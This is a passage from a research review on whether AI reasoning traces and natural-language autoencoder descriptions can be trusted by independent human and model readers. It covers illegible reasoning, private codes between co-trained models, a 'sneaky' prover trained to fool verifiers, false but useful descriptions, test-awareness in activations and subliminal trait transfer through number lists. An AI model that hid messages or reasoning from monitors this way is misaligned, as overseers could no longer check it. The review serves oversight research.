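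### Unreadable passages and what they do for the model

In 2025, Jose reported that frontier reasoning models sometimes write unreadable nonsense in the middle of otherwise sound reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary of the paper, removing those passages considerably reduced the models' performance, which suggested that the models used them even though people couldn't understand them.

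The evidence for part of this finding has since weakened. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist re-ran Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 on 100 science questions, using the same code but a different company's servers. GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, and the average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29% had scored above 7 in the original paper. The model's error rate also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish. The most likely explanation is that the original servers ran the model incorrectly and that this malfunction caused much of the nonsense.

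Jose accepted in the comments that bad server setups had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He still thinks that the models get some benefit from the unreadable text. Nostalgebraist's comparison doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that readable reasoning worked better. A model could do worse with gibberish than with clear reasoning, but worse still if the gibberish were removed. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports further trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and warns about relying on a language model as the judge.

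Other models do seem to write unreadable traces when they are working properly. Nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's o3 starts such questions in odd but readable language and soon becomes unintelligible. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by the research organisation METR. The fragment includes the line "Ear illusions."

A model may do worse without such a passage even if the passage contains no message. Extra tokens give the model more steps of computation whatever the words are, and a trace with a gap is unlike anything the model has learned to continue. Replacing the passage with unrelated text of the same length would separate the effect of the words from the effect of their length. If the words matter, giving the passage to other models would show whether only the model that wrote it can use it.

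## Human readers

People learned English differently from models, so they are much less likely than a second model to share a writer's private habits of wording. People's interpretations are also direct evidence of a text's plain reading, while a model's interpretation is only an estimate of it.

### A picture game with human listeners

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested the same speaker models with both model and human listeners. In its referential game, the listener chooses between two clip-art scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. Each speaker trained with a listener that learned alongside it. After training, all the speakers played with human listeners, who made 400 choices per speaker. Most also played with a frozen listener that had learned only from human-written captions.

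The speakers differed in how far training could change their English. One began with meaningless symbols. Others learned to caption pictures and also adjusted their weights to win the game. A third group kept the captioning model fixed, sampled 20 captions from it and learned only which one to send. The table gives success rates on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing scores 50%.

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Frozen listener | People |
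|---|---|---|---|
| Began with meaningless symbols | 98% | not tested | 50% |
| Captioning only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioning, then the game | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty on drift | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Captioning and the game together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Chose among captions by a learned score | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Chose among captions by modelling the listener | 83% | 84% | 86% |

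Across all nine speakers that composed their own English, people's scores correlated at about 0.86 with those of the frozen listener, an independent model, and at about 0.02 with those of the co-trained listener. Only the frozen listener's scores were a good guide to whether a person would understand.

Lazaridou and colleagues call the loss of grammar *structural drift*. One speaker, for example, wrote "camping" over and over. In *semantic drift*, the words no longer fit the picture. A speaker that chose among captions sent "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. It couldn't change the captioning model, so it presumably favoured some of that model's mistakes.

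*Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what a message means to a person and what it means to the listener trained with the speaker. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the co-trained listener picked correctly, perhaps because the pair used the sentence for a yellow hat or a darker picture. People initially did better with these captions than the co-trained listener did (92% against 88%). When training could also change both players' vision networks, the co-trained listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%. The speaker's code was in which caption it chose, so checking the captions for grammar or truth would have found almost nothing wrong.

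The automatic measures of drift varied in how well they predicted whether people understood a message. The best was the number of words a message shared with human captions of the picture, which differed significantly between understood and misunderstood messages for six of the nine speakers. The number of shared three-word sequences differed significantly for five speakers, and fluency under an ordinary language model for three. A captioning model's estimate of how well the message fitted the picture did not differ significantly for any speaker. All these measures ignore the other picture, so none could have detected the problem with "Mike has a hat".

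Lazaridou and colleagues then used the frozen listener to train new speakers, and it became a less reliable stand-in for people. With one speaker that chose among captions, the frozen listener and people had both scored 81%. After training with rewards from the frozen listener, the listener scored 93% and people scored 86%. With the speaker that learned captioning and the game together, both had scored 71%. After the same change, the listener scored 80% and people scored 68%. Like the frozen reader of the student summaries, the listener could no longer count as independent once it supplied the reward.

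### What researchers ask people to do

Human listeners in the picture game had to act on the message, but many later studies ask people only to rate a text or look for mistakes in it. Those tasks can miss a message written in code. Suppose a writer sends "The door is open and the lamp is off" when the door is closed and the lamp is on. A reader rating the sentence for clarity would give it the top score, and a reader looking for mistakes would find none without seeing the room. A reader using the sentence to predict the camera image would get both the door and the lamp wrong, and those errors would reveal the code.

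### Rating the text

Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning traces for medical calculations. Each participant saw five examples and scored, from 1 to 5, how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the traces. Ratings rose with how often different models agreed after reading the same traces, and less strongly with those models' accuracy.

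The survey compared only four sources of traces. Two were single models, and two were ensembles in which some models proposed candidates for each sentence and another model chose one. Four sources can be ranked in 24 ways, so even if people had ranked them exactly by model agreement, that match would occur by chance one time in 24. The paper's very small p-values come from tests of whether people rated one source above another, not whether their ranking followed model agreement. Pal and colleagues say they asked only for ratings mainly because participants often lacked the medical expertise that the calculations required.

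In one comparison from the same data, however, people rated GPT-OSS-20B's steps more than a full point lower for clarity than DAPO-Qwen-32B's, even though model readers were about equally accurate with the two models' traces (39% and 38%, respectively).

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found a larger mismatch in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They fine-tuned four small models on different kinds of traces to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces gave the best results for three of the four. The researchers then had 100 people rate the traces, with 25 people rating each kind.

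| Trace | "I understood the reasoning" (out of 5) | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek-R1 trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that trace | 4.55 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Correct trace generated by a program | 4.56 | 2.31 |

The program's traces, which people found easiest, were among the worst for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use raw traces to improve performance and write separate explanations for people.

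This is weaker evidence about transfer than it may seem. A model that trains on traces learns to produce similar ones, which is a different skill from reading a trace and using its content. Length could also explain much of the difference in ratings, because R1's traces are often very long and the summary prompt specified fewer than 100 words. People rated summaries of the same traces highly, so they could apparently follow the content once it was shorter.

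### Predicting from the text

Readers can feel that they understand a text without being able to use it, so measuring their confidence alone can mislead. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question. The participants guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance.

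Hong and Roth also asked participants to justify each guess. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but misled participants when they contained a persuasive detail that didn't settle that question. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

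Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a different kind of prediction, whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning affects the next one. They took reasoning traces for school-level mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. Eighty people then saw four earlier sentences and tried to pick the one whose removal would change what came next. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Taking longer, having a background in science or being familiar with reasoning models didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

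These scores don't show that people misread the sentences. In one example, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence that gives the distance is the tempting choice, but the model can do without it because the problem also gives the distance. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have begun by planning what to find first. A person who picked the sentence about distance may have understood every word without knowing how the model would use them. Levy and colleagues therefore give a reason to distrust readers' accounts of how a model reached its answer, but their test doesn't show whether the text means what it says about James.

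### Finding errors in the text

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that people can check. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school-level mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover plays two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The prover's reward is

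$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

After each round, a verifier with fresh weights learns from solutions by the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. Solutions written in the sneaky role give it examples of what would otherwise fool it. Wang and colleagues' speaker learned to exploit its frozen listener with nonsense, but here the next verifier can learn to reject such tricks.

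Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, people became slower and less accurate as its training went on. Its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. When the verifier was included in training, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

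The verifier is a retrained reader, since it learns from the prover's solutions. The people were outside readers, because they received no feedback on their judgements. So training a writer for one kind of reader also helped the other, which is more than one would expect from the relabelling argument. The benefit depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool, and legibility was poor.

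Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. This result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so it can't show whether their accuracy fell because the mistakes became subtler or because they were tired.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows a suggestion from the earlier work by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The solver therefore doesn't have to lose accuracy to be legible. The translator made solutions qualitatively easier to read without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves a study with human readers to future work.

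The reasoning formats people prefer can differ from those that help them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single mistake in some of the traces. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also reported more mistakes in correct traces, and they expressed high trust but little willingness to check the reasoning. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved in all six formats. This made the comparison fair but probably left mostly easy problems, where a plan helps less.

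### Whether model readers can stand in for people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers would like to use models instead. The frozen listener in the picture game and Kirchner and colleagues' verifier suggest this can work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an established correlation between model readers' scores and people's evaluations of explanations. On that basis, it trains a separate model reader on each type of explanation to estimate how useful that type would be to people.

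Hong and Roth got less encouraging results when they gave the same kind of prediction task to two model readers. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people answered, a model reader's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The scoring may explain part of the difference in gains. The model readers could decline to guess and apparently got no credit when they did, so an explanation could raise their scores just by making them answer more often.

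A model reader can also do well while hardly using the text. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the correct profession would score 50%. On several datasets the readers scored above 70% with only the names of the categories, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little, and two explanation methods got the same average score on the group of professions that included dentists, even though one explained "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth".

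Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that readers would have to rely on the explanations. The best-scoring explanation only revealed which category each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, adding more cases where the classifier is wrong, and using tasks that readers can't easily solve by themselves.

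In the picture game, nobody can tell which of two scenes is the target without the message, so a high score has to come from the message. Hong and Roth's readers, by contrast, could often guess GPT-4's answer from general knowledge, which models and people have in different amounts. A model is therefore probably a better stand-in for a person when the text is the only source of the answer and the writer has not trained to please that model. A student summary falls in between, because its reader has never met the pupil but may well know which questions most pupils get wrong.

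### Faults in tests with people

A human reader's knowledge can also hide gaps in a text. A doctor who sees the first half of a kidney function calculation may finish it from memory, which would mainly show that she knows medicine. Testing readers with no text or with shuffled text would provide a baseline for measuring how much the trace contributed. Non-experts, by contrast, may fail on a text that is clear to its intended readers. Levy et al. and Kirchner et al. avoided much of this difficulty by using school mathematics.

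People can also guess from style. By the end of Kirchner and colleagues' first round, a very small classifier could distinguish the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky one's almost perfectly, apparently from surface features. A person might use the same features without checking any arithmetic. The main human test reduced this risk by taking both correct and incorrect solutions from the same prover. A person who reads hundreds of texts by one writer can also gradually become a retrained reader, so Lazaridou and colleagues mixed speakers within each session to keep listeners from adapting to any one of them.

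Most of these studies are also small for the effects they look for. Hong and Roth would have needed roughly 9,200 independent answers with explanations, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some studies also had few writers. Kirchner and colleagues collected thousands of judgements, but on a handful of checkpoints from a few training runs, and Pal and colleagues had four sources of traces. Finding out whether texts that work for models generally work for people would take more writers, because adding participants only makes each writer's score more precise.

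## Texts that readers can use and that are still false

A text can help every reader even if most of its claims are false. Suppose a passage advertises a workshop on arpilleras, a kind of Latin American textile picture, and a description of the passage claims that the craft began in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. A reader who is given the description and must match it to this passage, a blog post about squats or a page about a Beethoven catalogue will still choose correctly, because only the workshop passage concerns a traditional craft. The reader has read the description literally and used it to make a correct prediction, but now has a false belief about arpilleras.

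Replacing the reader would not reveal the problem, because any English speaker would make the same correct choice. Paraphrasing the description would not reveal it either.

### An autoencoder that started from falsehoods

Claude wrote the claim about Portuguese villages on request, as training data for an experiment in August 2026. An NLA normally gets its warm start from Claude's honest attempts to describe what matters in a passage. Two researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that way and another on descriptions they had asked Claude to make false but related to the passage. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims in the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage and giving partial credit.

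| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods eventually reconstructed almost as well as the normal NLA, even though nearly everything it wrote was still false. Denamganaï cites this as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select descriptions that a reader can believe as written. The normal NLA supports the same conclusion, because its claims became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

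Training did remove one kind of falsehood. In a separate run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps, probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that never changes wastes some of them. By the same reasoning, a writer with little space would soon stop mentioning a caretaker who supposedly reads in the room every night. The writer might keep him if the original reader could learn something about the lamp from his appearances.

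The researchers suggest two explanations for the good reconstructions. First, a few true fragments may supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when Claude was inventing things, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the closing paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, explained 0.67 of the variance. Second, the false claims may vary with the passage in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. They may stay close to the passage's theme, or they may carry traces of the original text that no person would notice.

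These explanations differ in which readers the text could help. Anyone can use a correct quotation, and most readers can use a false claim on the right theme, but a subtle statistical trace might help only a reader trained on such descriptions. The researchers tested only the NLA's own reconstructor, which had learned from the false descriptions. Their result shows that false text can help a reader trained on it, but not how much it would help other readers.

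Denamganaï reports a finding by Audrey Anurin that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions from another model's NLA, even though those descriptions rely heavily on invented quotations. The swap lowered reconstruction quality by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the text, which a second model can understand even when the quotations around them are made up.

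### Themes, names and details

Larger NLAs can be much more accurate than the Qwen one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check descriptions from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and other entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. This NLA explained less of the variance than the Qwen one (0.61 against 0.70). The two evaluations used different judges and texts, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the Opus NLA's descriptions were much more accurate despite its lower reconstruction score.

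Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Recurrence can help in deciding which claims to check first, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same writer produced all ten descriptions and can repeat a mistake in each.

A text can pass many tests by getting the theme roughly right. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained a similar pair of models on activations from Qwen3-8B. The writer described each of 1,000 activations, and the reconstructor turned each description back into an activation. In 95.7% of cases, the reconstruction was closer to its own original than to any of the other 999.

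Chalnev cautions that this mostly confirms that the training works, not that the descriptions are good. In one example, the text has Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description has Sarah giving away marbles. The writer kept the structure, a female character handing over countable things, and changed everything else. Few of 1,000 random passages would fit that structure, so a description with the wrong names and objects could still be matched correctly. The original reader also did the matching, so a private code between writer and reader could account for part of the 95.7%.

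The descriptions did worse when the task required a specific fact. Given activations from arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =", the writer mostly produced numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the answer. On problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe at the same position recovered the first digit of the answer every time, so those activations held information that was missing from the text.

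Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, many of their apparent successes come from paraphrasing text near the activation, and when asked for specifics, they give confident but invented answers.

### Rejecting a near miss

Denamganaï measured how well the same readers could use an NLA's descriptions for two tasks. *Identification* means recognising which conversation a description belongs to. *Discrimination* means telling a true account of that conversation from a closely similar false one.

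The test used recorded conversations between people and chatbots, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, and the publicly released NLA for each model. A language model read each conversation and wrote short true accounts of its topic, the type of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It then produced up to eight rivals for each account by changing one or two claims, such as turning a "reality-shifting adventure" into a "time-traveling" one. Denamganaï kept a rival only if its new words did not appear in the conversation and a judge that had read the conversation preferred the true account regardless of which was shown first. For identification, the rivals were true accounts of eight other conversations.

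Each reader ranked the accounts in these lineups using a description, an activation or the transcript. The main reader was a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acting as a judge. A reconstructor can also serve as a reader, by turning the description and every account into activations and ranking the accounts by how close they come to the description. If $A$ is the share of rivals that a reader ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half, and $A_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its shuffled-text baseline, then

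$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - A_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

A gain of 0 means the evidence didn't help, and a gain of 1 means a perfect ranking. The correction matters because edited accounts can look edited. Even with a transcript of the wrong conversation, the judge scored 0.60 against the rivals, where chance is 0.50.

The table gives the gains for Qwen. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true account so that a reader couldn't succeed by recognising its original wording.

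| Reader and evidence | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, transcript | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| Judge, description | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, description | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, description | 64% | 18% | 7% |
| Linear probe, activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

Readers without the transcript gained 58% to 74% on identification and less than 20% on discrimination. In a full lineup of nine accounts, the judge's raw scores correspond to picking the right conversation about 75% of the time and the true account about 32% of the time. Given a description of another conversation, the judge would pick the true account about 22% of the time. It did better with Gemma's descriptions, gaining about 25% on discrimination, but this was still far less than it gained from a transcript.

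The reconstructors' gains nearly vanished when the true account was in new words. They had apparently been responding to its phrasing and not to its claims. The judge's gain held up, so a little information about specific claims does reach a reader who understands English. (The transcript's near-perfect score is partly built in, because Denamganaï had already discarded rivals that fooled a judge with the transcript. But a small model that only checks whether one text implies another also gained 63% from the transcript.)

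A private code is not the main cause of the failure. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor discriminated as well as Qwen's own and was somewhat better at identification, although it had never trained with Qwen's writer. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, but 18 points less after rewording. Denamganaï has not explained this reversal. Gemma's writer and reconstructor may therefore share some habits that outsiders miss, but readers discriminate poorly with both NLAs, including Qwen's, whose descriptions an outside reconstructor can use just as well.

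Low discrimination doesn't prove that a description is false either. A description that mentions only "a playful adventure story" is true but doesn't help a reader choose between reality-shifting and time travel. The writer may not have had access to that detail, since the linear probe recovered very little of it from the activation. A poor lineup score can come from vagueness, false claims, or an activation that has lost the detail, so the judged truth rates are needed to show that false claims are common.

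### Whether a hint changed the answer

An auditor could answer every question in those lineups from the transcript, without an NLA. Denamganaï also tested the question of whether a hint caused a model's answer, which an auditor can't determine from the transcript.

Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is D. The hint sometimes changed Qwen's answer to D. For comparison, Denamganaï used the same kind of hint to suggest the answer that Qwen had already given without one, and Qwen nearly always kept it. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint followed by the hinted letter. Only the run without the hint, which no reader saw, shows whether the hint changed the answer.

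A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish cases where the hint mattered from cases where it didn't. It ranked the first kind above the second about 73% of the time for Qwen on general-knowledge questions, and 87% of the time for Gemma. Yet none of the more than 1,000 descriptions at that point mentioned a hint. Readers with only the descriptions gained at most 8% in deciding which account of the answer was true, including in checks limited to hints for wrong options, where knowing the correct answers was not enough to succeed.

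The probe had the advantage of being trained on this exact question, and a general description can't cover everything an activation contains. Still, auditors might want an NLA for this kind of fact. When Denamganaï took Qwen's activation at the end of the hint instead, the descriptions echoed the hint's content whether or not the hint changed the answer. A reader could have found those descriptions accurate and still not known why the model answered as it did.

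### Pointing to a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a general account of why reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation but not for correctly characterising what the activation does. In their example, a state is described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words. The claim about softening bad news is rewarded only for its effect on the rebuilt activation, so a false claim about the state's purpose would earn the same reward if it had the same effect.

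They compare this to a police lineup. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, but the description doesn't establish what he did on the night of the crime.

Identifying and characterising are less distinct than this comparison implies, because what it takes to identify something depends on the alternatives. Mentioning a traditional craft is enough to separate the arpillera passage from one about squats, but separating it from a passage about Portuguese textiles would require getting the origin right. The closer the alternatives, the more accurate the description must be, and reconstruction training never requires the writer to rule out a nearly identical false account. Denamganaï's results also make the problem look worse than Šekrst and Geld's argument requires, because the lineup accounts concern only the content of the conversation, which should be easier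 to get right than the purpose of an internal state.

Defenders of NLAs can accept much of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in the original language. False details elsewhere in the descriptions didn't prevent the discovery. In a separate test, automated auditors with an NLA could find the hidden motive of a model deliberately trained to be misaligned, without access to its training data.

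Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. It almost always gave an even number. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. In another case, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

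Šekrst and Geld reply that these edits show the words pick out a part of activation space that affects behaviour. The evidence about what the state does came from watching the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also argue that outside confirmation is hardest to get where auditors need it most. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, descriptions from the Opus NLA less often mentioned being tested. We would expect this drop if the model believed it was being tested, but also if the activation only registered that a prompt looked artificial.

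The defenders have the better case when a description serves as a lead, since a false lead wastes some of an auditor's time and a good one can expose a serious fault. But the critics are more persuasive once an auditor reports a single sentence from a description as a finding. Even among checkable claims about themes, about a third of the Opus NLA's were wrong. Šekrst and Geld propose publishing the error rate for checkable claims and treating it as a minimum for uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, although, as they acknowledge, nothing guarantees that the two rates are related.

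### Testing readers with near misses

A test of an independent reader's predictions should be paired with a second test, in which the reader has to reject false statements that are close to the truth. Berthon and van der Schaar's invented students would suit this second test well, because their true misconceptions are recorded. Suppose a student fails any multiplication that involves a 9, but the summary attributes the failures to the number 7. A reader who trusts the summary will expect trouble with multiplication and may well predict better than a reader with no summary, but will wrongly choose 7 when asked which number causes the trouble.

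The reader should also be able to answer that the text doesn't give enough information to decide. A summary that mentions only "difficulty with some multiplications" would then count as vague, and the one that gives the 7 as the cause would count as false. Denamganaï's judge had to choose one account from every lineup, so its results can't distinguish vague texts from false ones.

The false alternatives should include the writer's own mistakes. Denamganaï made the alternatives by editing true accounts, without looking at what the NLA had written, and left the NLA's own fabrications to future work. A description that wrongly places a story at a market may do no harm if readers are choosing between a forest, a beach and a castle, but it will mislead them if the market is one of the choices. Experimenters could also check the claim about the market directly against the story, as the judges of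 NLA claims did, but a test with readers shows whether a false claim misleads them when it appears among true ones.

The test should use outside readers, because a retrained reader could pass by learning that this writer puts 7 when the problem is with 9. It also has to score readers' answers against the facts rather than by whether readers agree, because a mistaken text can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

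This test would also catch the invented caretaker in the room with the door and the lamp. An outside reader who got the door and the lamp right will say the caretaker is there when asked whether the room is empty.

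## How different and how capable the second reader must be

An outside reader can succeed without understanding a text if it shares a habit of wording with the writer. It can also fail on a clear text because it is weak at the task or doesn't know the subject. Experimenters can reduce the first problem by choosing readers that have less in common with the writer, and measure the second by testing the same reader on a text written by people.

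### Preferences carried by numbers

The best-known evidence that models respond to patterns people can't see is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

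According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, through seemingly unrelated numbers like "412, 533, 654" if the student shares its base model. Their theoretical explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects.

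The student acquires the preference by training on the numbers, so the finding applies most directly to retrained readers. Suppose a writer underrates pupils who answer slowly. A reader fine-tuned from the same base model on the writer's summaries might acquire that bias from incidental wording. It would then do well on a test that scores agreement with the writer because it shares the bias, not because of what the summaries say. An outside reader can't acquire a bias this way, but it may share some of the writer's habits from the start if both came from the same base model.

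Two follow-ups found no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals, with transfer from OLMo to Qwen models and from Qwen to OLMo. Qwen students named cats 2.0% of the time before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and 1.2% after. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model as the teacher gained about 17 percentage points at letter counting from training on those answers. A Nemotron student trained on them scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

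Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. They used small models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. They compared students of biased teachers with control students of unbiased ones. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

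| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance. In the last three rows, where the starting weights differ, the effects were small and appeared in fewer than one run in five, so a test of three animals could easily miss them.

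Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the preference. They recorded how often the biased teacher began a list with each number, then drew new numbers at random at those rates. In same-model Pythia pairs, the random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, and in OLMo pairs they produced 5% to 36%. In Pythia, much of the signal is in these frequencies, which anyone could count. The models differ in how training on the frequencies changes them, and people have no comparable response.

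The effect also weakens when the prompt changes. Nief and colleagues used a teacher that loved wolves to train a Qwen student, with Qwen's default instructions in place. At the best setting, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time when the same instructions were present and 13% when they were absent, against a baseline of 9%. An experimenter who retrains a reader could therefore change the prompt before testing it and check whether it still succeeds. Nief and colleagues attribute the whole phenomenon to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a Pythia model's weights.

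A hidden preference can pass between model families more easily if it lies in which texts are chosen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects, from existing pairs of better and worse answers, those whose ranking a biased instruction would most reinforce. Training on the selected pairs passes the bias to student models other than the one used to select them. A writer of textual states also selects when it decides which true facts to mention. The speaker that sent "Mike has a hat" when both pictures showed a hat made such a selection.

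### Mistakes that models share

Models from different families also tend to make the same mistakes without reading each other's texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a set of 349 models did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

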